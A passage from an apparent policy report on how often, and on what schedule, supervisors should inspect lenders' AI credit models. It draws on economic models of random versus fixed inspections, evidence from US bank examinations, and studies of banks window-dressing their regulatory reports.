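| Fixed dates | 1.4 years |
| Constant hazard | 3.2 years |
| Six months without inspections, then random | 3.1 years |
| One year without inspections, then random | 2.4 years |

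Fixed dates require more than twice as many inspections as a constant hazard. A supervisor that wants both information and effort can use a quiet period, a fixed time after each inspection during which it does not return. When the quiet period ends, it inspects a set share of firms and moves the rest into a pool from which it draws at random, regardless of how long each firm has waited. With a six-month quiet period, it would inspect about 21% of firms at six months and move the other 79% into the pool. This takes only about 5% more inspections than a constant hazard, and it avoids visits from which the supervisor would learn little.

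Varas and colleagues found that fixed dates become more attractive as inspections get cheaper or effort gets easier. But if quality changes very quickly and inspections are cheap enough to be frequent, the best schedule makes an inspection equally likely at any moment, because firms could improve their quality just before a known date.

While the lender is completing its tests, the supervisor mainly wants to know whether the model is fit for release, so a fixed review just before release makes sense. Once the model is in use, the supervisor mainly wants the lender to keep up its safeguards, which favours random dates. A quiet period after an inspection is harder to justify for AI if a vendor can replace the underlying model a week later, because the supervisor's information may already be out of date.

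In the model, the firm makes an effort only because inspection results are made public. Bank examiners keep their findings confidential, so a lender has less reason to make an effort. Fines could make up for this. Varas and colleagues expect that limited fines would move the best schedule towards fixed dates, because inspections would no longer have to provide all of the incentive.

### Reaching a goal or preventing a failure

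*Relational enforcement* (Achim and Knoepfle, 2024) reports Ball and Knoepfle's finding that random inspections give a firm better incentives when it must avoid a breakdown, while fixed inspections give better incentives when it must achieve a breakthrough.

In Ball and Knoepfle's model, a firm either works or shirks at each moment. Work produces breakthroughs at rate λ_G, and shirking produces breakdowns at rate λ_B. Either event ends the project. The supervisor commits in advance to the cheapest inspection schedule that keeps the firm working throughout, and shuts the project down if the firm fails an inspection.

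If inspections always reveal past shirking, fixed dates are cheapest when λ_G exceeds λ_B, and random inspections at a constant hazard rate are cheapest when λ_B exceeds λ_G. The two schedules cost the same when the rates are equal.

The reason is that a project may end before the inspector arrives. A firm that shirks until an inspection at time T expects a loss proportional to e^(−(λ_B+r)T), because a breakdown may end the project first. The supervisor's expected cost of an inspection planned for time T is proportional to e^(−(λ_G+r)T), because a breakthrough may make the inspection unnecessary.

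When breakdowns are the main danger, a distant inspection hardly worries a shirking firm, since its project will probably have failed by then. The supervisor does better when an inspection could come in any week. It cannot just choose at random between a very early and a very late date, because a firm that escaped the early one would know it was safe for a long time.

When breakthroughs matter more, a firm that shirks is likely to still have its project when a distant fixed inspection date arrives, so it has a lot to lose. Random timing would send inspectors early to some projects that were about to succeed anyway.

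In Ball and Knoepfle's numerical examples, random inspection dates cost 70% more than fixed ones for the breakthrough task, while fixed dates cost 32% more than random ones for the breakdown task.

Ball and Knoepfle then allow inspections to miss past shirking. The probability that a firm passes is

P(pass) = e^(−δs)

where s is the total time the firm has spent shirking and δ is the rate at which shirking leaves evidence. If δ is 5 a year, a firm passes with a probability of 66% after one month of shirking, 29% after three months and 8% after six.

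A firm that has just passed is likely to pass again soon afterwards, even if it has started shirking, because little new evidence has had time to build up. This is a reason to space inspections out. Fixed dates are now best for breakthrough tasks and also for breakdown tasks in which λ_B is only moderately larger than λ_G. If λ_B is above a certain cutoff, the best schedule starts with a quiet period of length

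τ = (1/δ) × ln(1 + δ/(λ_B − λ_G))

When the quiet period ends, the supervisor inspects immediately with a set probability. Otherwise, inspections arrive at a constant rate from then on. In one of Ball and Knoepfle's examples, δ is 5 and λ_B exceeds λ_G by 1. If time is measured in years, the quiet period lasts about four months. The supervisor inspects about two-thirds of firms as soon as it ends, and the others wait another five months on average. Better evidence shortens the quiet period, because inspectors can learn something new sooner.

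Varas and colleagues recommend a similar schedule, but for a different reason. Their supervisor waits because it values information, while the supervisor in Ball and Knoepfle's model waits because an early inspection would put little pressure on the firm.

The two models lead to different conclusions about whether random timing has a general advantage. In the model by Varas and colleagues, a firm that shirked in April can still reach high quality by December, so it needs a fresh incentive every day. In Ball and Knoepfle's model, evidence of shirking in April never disappears, so a single fixed date can deter shirking throughout the gap between inspections. Random timing then has no advantage unless breakdowns are likely enough.

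In Ball and Knoepfle's model, random dates become best again if firms can quickly clear away evidence by working just before an inspection. A supervisor of AI systems can partly control whether deployers can do this. If it sees only the current settings, a lender that switched off human review in April can switch it back on the day before a December inspection. Requiring logs that the lender cannot edit would let the supervisor still find the change in December.

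Completing tests looks like a breakthrough task because work brings the finish closer, which suggests inspecting at fixed milestones. Random inspection dates, perhaps after a period with no inspections, seem better suited to maintaining safeguards, which looks like a breakdown task.

### Whether firms believe the schedule

The analyses so far assume that the supervisor carries out its chosen schedule. Achim and Knoepfle dropped this assumption. In their model, a firm reports its own violations and pays fines, and the supervisor inspects to check that reports of compliance are true. If the firm always complies and reports honestly, the supervisor knows the result of every inspection in advance and is tempted to skip inspections to save their cost.

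On a fixed schedule, the firm notices a missed inspection immediately. It concludes that the supervisor has stopped paying attention and stops complying. The supervisor wants to avoid this, so it inspects on time. On a random schedule, the firm cannot tell a skipped inspection from a long gap that arose by chance. If the chance of an inspection is 2% each week, about 35% of gaps last more than a year even if the supervisor never skips an inspection.

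*Relational enforcement* (Wagner and Knoepfle, 2021), an earlier version of the paper, explains why random inspections remain possible but are no cheaper than fixed ones when the supervisor has made no binding commitment. Such a supervisor will choose at random between March and June only if both dates cost it the same in the long run. In that case it could inspect in March every time at no extra cost, and the earlier version shows that it can do this while still giving the firm enough reason to comply.

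Wagner and Knoepfle think this may help explain why the US Federal Aviation Administration requires aircraft inspections at fixed intervals. Varas and colleagues attribute the same practice to the value of information about safety. Both explanations are plausible, and we cannot tell which is right from the fixed intervals alone.

In Achim and Knoepfle's model, random inspections are strictly cheaper than fixed-date ones if the supervisor can commit. As firms become able to change their compliance more quickly, the cost of fixed-date inspections rises without limit, while the cost of random ones falls. This is because a firm that knows the date can break the rules and return to compliance before the next visit. A lender can switch human review off and on within a day, so a supervisor of AI has a lot to gain from making its commitment believable.

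In some models, the inspector has a motive of its own. *Governing AI Forgetting* (2026) studies unannounced audits of whether AI operators have removed the influence of deleted data from their models, and assumes that the auditor wants to maximise its expected revenue from fines, minus its costs. Such an auditor has a reason to visit firms that might be breaking the rules, but less reason as they start to comply. The supervisor in Achim and Knoepfle's model gains nothing from fines, which is closer to how a public authority should behave.

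Achim and Knoepfle suggest two ways to make random inspections credible. One is to have one body schedule them and another carry them out. In German banking supervision, the European Central Bank or the national regulator, BaFin, schedules inspections and the Bundesbank carries them out. The scheduling body does not bear the cost of the visits, so it has less reason to skip them.

The other way is to inspect a fixed share of a large group of firms and publish the records. Even with ten frontier developers, a supervisor could draw one name every five weeks, put the name back each time, and choose a random day for the visit. Each developer would face about a 2% chance of inspection each week, and outsiders could check that the supervisor carried out ten or eleven inspections a year.

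A supervisor can also keep inspecting because it needs data. *Data-Driven Monitoring and Deterrence in a Changing Environment* (Che, Kim and Mierendorff, 2026) models a hidden risk that comes and goes, such as a new method of attacking computer systems. The supervisor learns about the risk only by monitoring, so if it values this knowledge, it monitors more than the immediate benefit would justify. Firms anticipate this and commit fewer violations. But this deterrent effect disappears if firms can see the same data on detected violations as the supervisor.

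This result partly conflicts with the advice to publish records. A sensible compromise would be for the supervisor to publish the number of inspections at the end of each year and keep recent findings private, so that outsiders could check its diligence without learning where it expects trouble.

The commitment problem matters less for tests before release, because a lender will notice if nobody comes to a scheduled review. Before a supervisor switches to random dates for safeguards, it should arrange a way to prove that it is inspecting.

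### Where AI does not fit the models

Ball and Knoepfle assume that only work brings a breakthrough. Fixed milestones therefore suit safety testing only if the lender cannot release the model until someone has checked the results. Without such a requirement, the lender can release the model sooner by skipping tests, which makes a later failure more likely, so the task is closer to preventing a breakdown.

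Their model also assumes that everyone sees a breakdown and that it ends the project. But a credit model that wrongly refuses applicants may run for a year before anyone notices. When choosing dates, a supervisor should therefore count only the failures that would come to light and end the model's use. If few would, the risk of breakdowns is a weak argument for random timing. The supervisor may still want random dates because a lender could restore its safeguards just before a known inspection.

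A failed inspection is also less serious in practice than in Ball and Knoepfle's model, where it ends the project. Bank examiners usually tell a bank to fix the problem, and the bank often keeps the system running while it does so. With a milder penalty, the supervisor has to inspect more often on either kind of schedule. It may be unable to afford enough random inspections to deter violations, as with the $600,000 penalty.

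None of these models lets a firm choose when to release a product. A lender that expects examiners in March can wait until April to release its product, and the models leave out the effects of that delay. A constant hazard removes this reason to wait, because the risk of inspection in the months after release is the same whenever the firm releases. A fixed review can also avoid the problem if its date is set by the release rather than the calendar.

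## Choosing how often to inspect: evidence from bank examinations

A supervisor has to decide how many inspections to pay for, whether their dates are fixed or random. The right number depends on how long an inspection's findings stay accurate and on what firms do when inspectors come less often. Economists have studied both questions in US banking.

### How long findings stay useful

At the end of a full examination, US examiners rate the bank from 1 (best) to 5 (worst). In the early 1990s the rating covered capital, asset quality, management, earnings and liquidity. Hirtle and Lopez (1999) measured how old a rating can get before it stops helping a supervisor judge the bank's current condition.

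*How Frequently Should Banks Be Examined?* (Lopez 1999) explains how Hirtle and Lopez tested whether a bank's old rating was still informative. Using ratings from 1989 to 1995, they forecast each new rating in two ways. One forecast used only the bank's recent financial statements, which supervisors receive without visiting. The other also used the bank's previous rating and the time since examiners gave it. Hirtle and Lopez then compared the probabilities that the two forecasts gave to the rating the examiners actually assigned. If that probability was 80% with the old rating and 40% without it, the old rating still held information that the financial statements lacked.

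For 1990 and 1991, when many banks were in trouble, ratings up to six or seven quarters old improved the forecasts. In the calmer years that followed, ratings helped for ten to twelve quarters. For banks that examiners had rated 3 or worse, they helped for only three to six quarters in both periods.

These figures are upper limits, because a rating loses value gradually and is nearly worthless by the end. Lopez therefore concluded that supervisors should return sooner, and that yearly examinations were reasonable. An 18-month cycle is six quarters, which in a bad year is almost as long as a healthy bank's rating stays useful. A bank also qualifies for the longer cycle partly because of its last rating, which may be out of date well before examiners return.

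The data are about thirty years old, and they concern a bank's overall condition. They don't show how long a finding about one credit model stays accurate.

### When examiners come six months later

Supervisors examine weak banks more often, so it is hard to tell from a simple comparison whether frequent examinations help. *The Effects of Supervision on Bank Performance* (Rezende and Wu, 2013) avoids this problem by comparing healthy banks just under the size limit for the 18-month cycle with nearly identical banks just over it.

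The limit was $250 million in assets for most of the 1990s and early 2000s, then rose to $500 million. This change let Rezende and Wu separate the effect of examinations from anything else that changes when a bank reaches one of those sizes. They used data from 1994 to 2012 and included only banks that met every other condition for the longer cycle. Examinations were about 98 days closer together at banks just over the limit than at banks just under it. The difference was less than six months partly because examiners don't keep exactly to the legal intervals.

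In essence, the effect of an extra day between examinations is

effect per day = (jump in the outcome at the limit) / (jump in days between examinations at the limit)

| Outcome | Change when examinations are 100 days closer together | Average bank |
|---|---|---|
| Return on equity | +1.68 percentage points | about 12% |
| Bad loans, as a share of all loans | −0.64 points | about 1% |
| Loans written off, as a share of all loans | −0.09 points | about 0.4% |
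| Money set aside for loan losses, as a share of all loans | −0.16 points | about 0.4% |

The banks' interest margins hardly changed. Rezende and Wu think more frequent examinations led banks to hold safer loans, or helped them tell safe borrowers from risky ones. Examiners explain a bank's weaknesses to its managers and also threaten sanctions, and the study cannot separate the effect of advice from that of deterrence.

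A fall of 0.64 points is very large when the average is 1%, so the direction of the effect is more believable than its size. Emmons (2012), in a *Discussion of “The Effects of Supervision on Bank Performance”*, objected that an earlier draft covered only small US banks and could not be generalised to large ones. This matters for AI because frontier developers, like the largest banks, are very different from a $500 million lender.

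### When examiners nearly disappear

In September 1983 a federal office that supervised savings and loan associations, or thrifts, in five southern states moved from Little Rock to Dallas. Thrifts mostly made home loans. The office gave its staff little time and small relocation packages, and 37 of the 48 people in its supervision division resigned. Only two field supervisors remained to cover almost 500 thrifts. Examiners worked for a separate body in Washington, but the move disrupted them too, and the number of examinations didn't recover until 1986.

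Kandrac and Schlusche (2018), in *The Effect of Bank Supervision on Risk Taking*, compared federally chartered thrifts in these states with thrifts elsewhere subject to the same rules. The thrifts that lost their supervisors increased risky property investments by about 7 percentage points of their assets. In an earlier draft with the same title, Kandrac and Schlusche (2017) estimated that the increase averaged 3.5 to 5 points and passed 7 points by the end of 1985. Such investments had made up about 7.5% of these thrifts' assets before the move, so the share roughly doubled in two years.

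The affected thrifts also grew 15% to 21% faster. Excluding items such as goodwill and deferred losses, their capital fell by about 1% of assets relative to other thrifts. Heavy use of those items slightly raised their reported capital ratios, so a supervisor who saw only those ratios would have thought the thrifts were getting safer.

Oil prices don't seem to explain the pattern, even though Texas and Louisiana depended on oil. Kandrac and Schlusche found the same pattern when they compared Arkansas with neighbouring Missouri, where oil mattered little. Commercial banks in the affected states could make similar loans but had a different supervisor, and they showed no such change.

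Kandrac and Schlusche estimate that the loss of supervision caused about 24 extra failures and cost the deposit insurance fund $5.4 billion, or over $10 billion in 2018 dollars. They call this calculation naive. They took the link between risky assets and failure at thrifts elsewhere, applied it to the extra risk, and multiplied the resulting number of failures by the average cost of a failure in the district. *The Effect of Bank Supervision and Examination on Risk Taking* (Kandrac and Schlusche 2021), the published version, says those failures were so expensive because supervisors took longer to close insolvent thrifts and more bad assets ended up with the insurance fund.

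In early 1986, other districts lent 250 supervisors and examiners for six weeks of intensive examinations. Many thrifts had not had a full examination for two or three years. The 2017 draft reports that the extra risk-taking stopped when the borrowed staff arrived.

Supervision almost vanished in this case, so the $5.4 billion can't be used to estimate the cost of moving from a 12-month examination cycle to an 18-month one. Congress had only recently allowed thrifts to make many of the risky loans, and most of their managers had little experience with them. A lender that has just started using AI to make credit decisions is in a similar position, which is a good reason not to begin with a long inspection cycle.

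### Examinations and the figures banks report

Supervisors who visit less often rely more on what banks report between visits. *Loss Underreporting and the Auditing Role of Bank Exams* (Gunther and Moore, 2002) tests how reliable those reports are by comparing the original figures in 25,514 year-end reports for 1996 to 1998 with the figures on file in May 2000, after any corrections.

Of the banks that examiners visited in the first quarter of the next year, 6.3% had lowered the capital figure they originally reported, compared with 2.8% of banks that had no examination that year. Among banks whose rating the examiners cut in that quarter, the share was 18.2%.

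Examiners visit troubled banks sooner, and those banks may correct their accounts more often even without an examination. Gunther and Moore therefore used the time left in each bank's examination cycle, which affects when examiners come but should not otherwise affect corrections. They estimated that an examination in the first half of the year raised the chance that a bank would increase its reported provision for loan losses by 1.4 to 2.1 percentage points, depending on the year. Few banks were affected, but the corrections were large, averaging more than 0.6% of assets at examined banks that raised their provisions. Examinations led to corrections even at banks that already had good ratings.

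This makes Rezende and Wu's result more convincing, because if examiners push banks to admit losses, banks examined more often should report more losses, yet they reported fewer. It also weakens the case for replacing visits with off-site monitoring, because the reports that off-site staff read are accurate partly because of the visits. A supervisor overseeing AI would have the same problem if it relied on a lender's own error rates.

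### Whether banks time their conduct

These studies mostly measure how much supervision banks get, not whether banks behave differently at different points in the examination cycle. Rezende and Wu compared banks with longer and shorter cycles. The thrifts lost their supervisors unexpectedly, so they had no schedule to plan around. Gunther and Moore had to assume that a bank's place in the cycle affects its corrections only through examiners' visits. A bank that corrected its old accounts shortly before an expected visit would violate that assumption.

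Gunther and Moore tested whether examinations after longer gaps led to more corrections, as they should if banks hide more losses the longer they go without a visit. They found no convincing evidence of this. But the test covered 1996 to 1998, good years when banks had few losses to hide, so it could easily have missed such a pattern.

Research by Agarwal, Lucca, Seru and Trebbi, which Rezende and Wu summarise, is closer to the question. It covers state banks that federal and state regulators take turns examining. After a federal examination and before the next state one, banks reported more bad loans, lower returns and higher capital ratios. Most of the change came from stricter reporting rather than changes in the loans themselves. So banks' reports vary with a rotation they can predict. Banks may be delaying bad news until the stricter examiners arrive, or federal examiners may be better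 at forcing corrections. Nursing-home payrolls are much better evidence of timing, because they show what homes did week by week.

### Longer cycles and narrower examinations since 2025

US agencies have recently made examinations of smaller banks less frequent and narrower. The best-known change is the new $6 billion limit for the 18-month cycle. Sanneh (2026) reports in *Regulators allow more banks to opt for 18-month exam cycle* that as many as 188 banks may qualify as a result. When the OCC announced the change with the other agencies, it argued that the longer cycle appropriately saves time and resources at low-risk institutions.

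A less visible change affects many more banks and probably matters more for AI. In *Examinations* (2025), the OCC dropped every examination task at community banks that its own policy, but not the law, had required. Community banks here include those with up to $30 billion in assets. Since 1 January 2026, examiners no longer have to assess the risk of unfair lending in every cycle or check every quarter whether a bank has fixed the problems they found, though they can still do either when they think it necessary. The OCC said that most community banks are well run and low-risk, and that oversight should not unduly distract them from serving customers.

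If the lender in the running example is a community bank supervised by the OCC, examiners could now complete a full examination without asking whether its credit model treats applicants fairly. If they find a fault and tell the lender to correct it, many months might pass before they check the correction.

The agency also loosened its timetables for validating models and for examining lending in poorer areas. The OCC clarified that community banks need not validate their models every year, according to the law firm Orrick (2025). In May, the OCC (2026) announced that it would also use discretion in timing examinations under the Community Reinvestment Act. These examinations, which assess how well banks meet the credit needs of their whole communities, used to take place every 24 to 75 months.

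*Supervising failing banks* (2026), a set of research slides, describes the effectiveness of supervision as hotly debated. Some critics think supervisors miss risks and act too late, while others think they restrict credit too much. The first criticism supports better examinations, and the second supports fewer or lighter ones.

The most direct evidence against the longer cycle comes from Rezende and Wu, who studied the same legal change at smaller banks and found that later examinations were associated with more bad loans. Bank Director's *When All The Examiners Left* (2020) similarly said that the thrift study had become more relevant as some banks moved to an 18-month cycle. The longer cycle may also save banks less than it appears to. *The Value of Regulators as Monitors* found that banks lost market value after the Federal Reserve reduced its off-site surveillance, and that they seemed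 to spend more on internal audits to compensate.

The agencies' case for a longer cycle is reasonable in good times. Liberty Street Economics, the New York Fed's research blog, reported in 2020 that close supervision brings larger benefits in downturns than in normal times. That suggests a longer cycle does little harm if the supervisor can shorten it quickly. Shortening it requires spare examiners, and in 1986 the thrift supervisors had to borrow theirs from ten other districts.

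### A finding about a model that keeps changing

Suppose the lender releases its credit model in November 2026 and the vendor replaces the underlying AI model every four months, in January, May and September, though real intervals will vary. Examiners test the system in March 2027 and find that it treats similar applicants alike.

The version examiners tested stays in use for two more months. On a 12-month cycle, the lender then runs untested versions for ten months and replaces two of them without any examiner having seen them in operation. On an 18-month cycle, those figures rise to sixteen months and four versions.

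A new version usually has much in common with the old one, so the March finding doesn't become worthless in May. Suppose instead that each replacement has a fixed chance of leaving it true, and that once it stops being true it stays that way. The chance that it still holds after n replacements is

P = pⁿ

where p is the chance that it survives one replacement.

| Date | Replacements since the examination | Chance the finding holds if p is 80% | If p is 50% |
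|---|---|---|---|
| April 2027 | 0 | 100% | 100% |
| June 2027 | 1 | 80% | 50% |
| October 2027 | 2 | 64% | 25% |
| February 2028 | 3 | 51% | 13% |
| June 2028 | 4 | 41% | 6% |

By February 2028, just before the next examination on a 12-month cycle, the finding is little better than a coin toss even if p is 80%. If the lender was a healthy bank in March 2027, its overall rating would still be somewhat useful both then and in June 2028.

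Examiners can estimate p by running the same set of test applications through several successive versions and counting how often a result carries over. The value will differ between findings. A limit on what the system can access may hold through nearly every replacement if the lender enforces it outside the model, while the system's error rate for self-employed applicants may change each time.

With enough banks, a supervisor could also repeat Hirtle and Lopez's analysis for AI. The supervisor would forecast each new test result from the bank's monitoring data alone, then check whether adding the previous result improves the forecast. If it doesn't, the previous result was too old to be useful.

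### What a 12- or 18-month cycle can check

An examiner who comes once a year can still learn a lot about the lender itself. Vendors' updates don't usually change who may shut the system down, whether its testers are independent of the loan sales staff, or whether the contract requires the vendor to announce new versions. Examiners can also check whether the lender tested each new version before using it, and what it did when a test failed. If the lender caught and fixed a fault in September, that is better evidence about next January's version than a good test result from last March.

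These findings probably stay valid longer than a test of one version, but they may not stay valid for Hirtle and Lopez's six to twelve quarters, which apply to ratings of whole banks. Staffing can change especially quickly. The Little Rock office lost three-quarters of its supervision staff in a single move, and a small lender may have only two or three people who can test a model. A 12-month cycle therefore seems a sensible maximum for AI controls until supervisors have measured how quickly those controls change.

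Examiners can check versions they missed if the lender has kept them, along with its decision logs and test results. In March 2028 they could rerun the September version and find that it wrongly refused some applicants. They could then make the lender review those refusals, although the applicants would have waited months. If the vendor has deleted the old version, examiners have only the logs.

If the supervisor in this example visits only once a year, the lender spends most of the year using versions the supervisor has not examined. To examine every version at least once, the supervisor would have to visit every four months. If those visits fell midway between replacements, the lender would still use each version for two months before the supervisor examined it.

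Yearly examinations are therefore most useful for checking how the bank itself tests and replaces its models. But in August 2026, federal regulators adopted standards meant to shift examiners' attention from process and documentation to material financial risks, according to Law360's *OCC, FDIC Raise Bar For Examiners To Criticize Banks*. If examiners apply the standards strictly to AI, they may have to wait until a bad model causes losses before they can criticise how the bank tests it.

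## Choosing the date a report describes: evidence from bank reporting

Many of the figures that banks send their supervisors between examinations describe a single day, and a bank that knows the date in advance can arrange its finances to look stronger that day. American banks did this in the 1860s, and some of the world's largest banks do it now.

### Asking about a day that has already passed

When Congress created national banks in 1863, it required them to report their condition on the first day of each quarter. Banks knew the dates in advance and prepared for them. In 1869 Senator Sherman told the Senate that banks were "generally doctored up or prepared for these reports", contracting just before each date and expanding again after it.

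Congress changed the rule that year to require national banks to report, at least five times a year, their condition at the close of "any past day" that the Comptroller of the Currency chose, according to the House Committee on Government Operations' *"Window Dressing" in Bank Reports* (1963). J. L. Robertson, a governor of the Federal Reserve, told a hearing of the same committee that the Comptroller might write to every national bank on 5 March and ask for its balance sheet as of 3 March. By then a bank could no longer change what it had done on 3 March, and making a false entry would be a crime.

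For about 45 years, Comptrollers chose dates that banks did not expect and seldom used the same one two years running. From about 1914, they habitually asked about the last business days of June and December. Between 1914 and 1961, only six of the June and December requests were for any other day. The law hadn't changed, but banks could now guess two of the dates. A rule that lets a supervisor ask about any past day keeps banks from predicting the date only if the supervisor keeps varying it.

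### Deposits that went in a circle

By 1963, supervisors believed that about half of the 200 largest banks dressed up their reports, compared with only a handful of banks ten years earlier. These were impressions, and the committee said that no valid statistics existed.

Most of these banks wanted to look bigger than their rivals. In one method, three banks each deposited $1 million in a circle, bank A with bank B, bank B with bank C, and bank C with bank A. Each bank then had an extra $1 million of deposits and a claim on another bank that counted as nearly cash, so it looked larger and safer. The banks reversed the deposits after the reporting date. Two banks could not do this alone, because official reports required them to subtract what they owed each other. The scheme broke no federal criminal law, since the deposits really took place and the banks recorded them accurately.

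In December 1962 the supervisors departed from their habit and asked for figures as of Friday 28 December, one business day before the date most banks expected. Many large banks also voluntarily published statements for 31 December. Between the two dates, deposits at the hundred largest banks rose from $121 billion to almost $129 billion. Nine banks reported increases of more than 10%, and one reported 34%. Some of the increase may have been ordinary year-end business, but the supervisors agreed that most of it was window dressing.

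### Why the committee wanted more than surprise dates

The committee thought more surprise dates would reduce window dressing in the required reports but not end it. Banks could still publish a voluntary statement for any day they liked. Some large banks put the required report in a newspaper with few readers and the more flattering voluntary statement in a big advertisement elsewhere.

Robertson had three further objections. Economists needed figures for the same date each year, because deposits and loans vary a great deal even within a week. Banks found it hard to reconstruct items they did not total every day, so they sometimes estimated those figures. And a bank that inflated its deposits in a required year-end report paid a larger deposit insurance premium. If supervisors asked about 18 December instead, the bank could inflate its voluntary year-end statement without paying more.

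No bank would stop first either, for fear of looking smaller than its competitors. The agencies had a similar problem. In June 1963 the Comptroller proposed asking banks for figures as of 14 June, but the other two agencies outvoted him and chose the last business day of the month.

The committee recommended that each bank certify that its reports, including voluntary ones, contained no window dressing. Supervisors would publish the names of banks that certified falsely and refer them for possible prosecution. A bank that moved deposits in a circle would then be making a false statement by certifying its report, even if every entry in its books was correct. But examiners would still have had to tell these deposits from ordinary ones, and the agencies said they had too few examiners to do that routinely.

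### Euro-area banks before reporting dates

Today large banks more often want to look smaller, because regulators require more capital from a bank that looks big or heavily indebted. One easy way to shrink is to do fewer repurchase agreements, or repos. A repo is in effect a short loan, in which a bank sells a security and agrees to buy it back soon afterwards, often the next day.

Bassi, Behn and colleagues, in *Window dressing of regulatory metrics*, tracked the daily repos of 36 large euro-area banks from September 2016 to June 2021. The amount on the banks' balance sheets fell at every quarter-end in the period. The fall was about 12.5%, or €66 billion, before quarter-ends and up to 25%, or €132 billion, before year-ends.

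The order of the cuts is good evidence that banks made them on purpose. They began cutting two-week repos ten or eleven trading days before the reporting date, one-week repos five or six days before, and overnight repos only in the last two days. In each case, banks were avoiding contracts that would still be open on the reporting date. The interest rate on repos fell at the same time, which suggests that banks wanted to borrow less, not that lenders had withdrawn.

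The banks with the most to gain from cutting their repo borrowing cut it most. Repo borrowing lowers a bank's leverage ratio, which compares its capital with its total exposures and must stay above a regulatory minimum. Banks in the lower half for leverage ratios cut their repos by €1.7 billion more at quarter-ends than banks in the upper half, and by a further €2.3 billion at year-ends. Bassi and colleagues found no such difference between banks with high and low risk-weighted capital ratios, which give cash a weight of zero.

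### Derivatives and the capital threshold

At year-end, the largest banks have another reason to shrink. The Basel Committee, which sets international standards for bank supervision, scores each one on its importance to the world's financial system. Banks that score at least 130 are global systemically important banks, or G-SIBs, and must hold extra capital. The requirement starts at 1% of risk-weighted assets and rises in steps at scores of 230, 330, 430 and 530.

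The score is a weighted average of more than a dozen measures. For each measure, a bank's score is

score = 10,000 × (the bank's amount / the total for all banks in the sample)

One measure, with a weight of 6.67%, is the face value of the derivatives that a bank trades directly with other parties. If a bank holds 10% of the total, this measure adds about 67 points to its overall score. Cutting its derivatives by 15% for the reporting date would lower that score by about nine points if no other bank made cuts. A bank with a score of 235 would drop below 230 and need half a percentage point less capital, which is $5 billion if its risk-weighted assets are $1 trillion.

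If every other bank cuts by 15% and this one does not, its score rises by about ten points. As in 1963, each bank has a reason to cut because the others are cutting.

Naylor, Corrias and Welz (2024), in *Arbitraging the G-SIB framework*, tested whether banks respond to these thresholds. They used quarterly figures from 2010 to 2022 for 70 banks, which together held 97% of the world's directly traded derivatives. For each bank, they compared the year-end amount with the average of the quarter-ends on either side. They then compared banks that could expect to score just below a threshold with the other banks, before and after the extra capital requirement began in 2016. The other banks were above a threshold or far from one, so they had less to gain from a small cut.

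This method is called difference-in-differences. It removes anything that affects both groups equally, such as a general slowdown in December:

effect = (change in year-end cuts at banks just below a threshold) − (change at the other banks)

Before 2016 the two groups made similar year-end cuts. Afterwards, banks just below a threshold cut significantly more. Naylor and colleagues attribute about €30 trillion of the year-end reduction, nearly half of it, to the G-SIB rules. This amount is 3% to 5% of the world total. It is face value, the amount used to calculate payments, and banks would lose far less even if the contracts went badly. The researchers found a similar pattern for repos but are more cautious about it, because a bank's ability to cut repos depends heavily on its type of business.

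### Testing the banks' rebuttal

The Financial Services Forum, which represents the eight US G-SIBs, argues that the evidence does not show systematic window dressing by its members. It compared their scores with those of 29 smaller US banks that are far from G-SIB status and so, it says, have no reason to window dress. Between the third and fourth quarters of each year from 2018 to 2023, scores in both groups sometimes rose and sometimes fell. The Forum thinks tax planning, year-end accounting and customer contract renewals may explain the falls.

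These explanations are reasonable for the half of the reduction in derivatives that Naylor and colleagues do not attribute to the rules, but they don't explain the other half. Tax planning also happened before 2016, and there is no obvious reason it would have started to affect banks just below a threshold more than other banks.

The Forum's test could also easily miss window dressing. It pools all eight members, although a member far from a threshold gains little by cutting its derivatives. It also compares the fourth quarter only with the third. Suppose a bank's derivatives would normally grow from 100 in September to 105 in December and 110 in March. If the bank cuts them to 102 at year-end, the Forum's method shows a rise of 2%, while the method used by Naylor and colleagues shows a cut of about 3%.

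The smaller banks are an imperfect comparison as well, because they have other reasons to look small on a reporting date. Torstensson and Welz (2023), in *Policy options to address window dressing in the G-SIB framework*, cite research by Jaafar, Polizzi and Reghezza which found that US banks window dressed their repos. The banks probably did so to lower their deposit insurance premiums, which depend on quarter-end amounts. The premium, which in 1963 discouraged banks from inflating their deposits, now seems to encourage them to shrink at quarter-end.

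The Forum is right that a fall in a bank's score does not reveal the bank's motive. But Torstensson and Welz point out that a misleading year-end figure is a problem whatever the cause. A supervisor that only wants accurate figures can change how it measures them without first proving that any bank is deliberately lowering its score for the reporting date.

### Averaging over the whole year

Torstensson and Welz recommend reporting averages. The idea is nearly as old as the quarterly reports. In 1864 Congress required all national banks to publish monthly statements of their average loans, deposits and cash, but it dropped this requirement in 1869 when it introduced the past-day rule.

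Suppose a bank has a $100 billion repo book and halves it for five days around the end of the year. A year-end snapshot shows $50 billion. A daily average over the year shows

(360 × $100 billion + 5 × $50 billion) / 365 = $99.3 billion

Averages over fewer dates fall in between. The last column below shows how many days the bank would have to keep its book halved to report $50 billion, if each cut lasts five days.

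| What the bank reports | Figure after one five-day cut at year-end | Days of cuts needed to report $50 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Year-end snapshot | $50 billion | 5 |
| Average of four quarter-ends | $87.5 billion | 20 |
| Average of twelve month-ends | $95.8 billion | 60 |
| Daily average | $99.3 billion | 365 |

A bank that reports a daily average can report a smaller book only by running a smaller one. An average of quarter-end figures is a weaker safeguard than it looks, because banks already cut their repos at every quarter-end, as Bassi and colleagues showed.

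Some evidence suggests that averaging changes how banks behave. Torstensson and Welz cite Munyan's finding that window dressing in repos was especially noticeable at European and Japanese banks, which report only quarter-end figures. US banks, which also report daily averages, did it less. The deposit insurance result shows the limit of averaging, since a bank still has a reason to cut back on the reporting date if even one calculation that matters to it uses a single day's figure.

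Daily averages cost more to collect and check. Torstensson and Welz think the benefits probably outweigh the costs, and suggest keeping the costs down by averaging only the measures that banks can change most easily. They advise against requiring averages only from G-SIBs, because banks just below the G-SIB threshold would then have a stronger reason to stay below it.

The Basel Committee proposed using averages in March 2024. It asked for views on averaging quarter-end, month-end or daily figures and preferred daily ones, according to Retail Banker International's *Big banks called out for window dressing their balance sheets*. The committee published its final amendments against window dressing on 16 October 2026, according to the Bank for International Settlements' *Basel Committee finalises measures to address window-dressing in the G-SIB framework* (2026). They will affect banks only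 once national authorities adopt them in their own rules.

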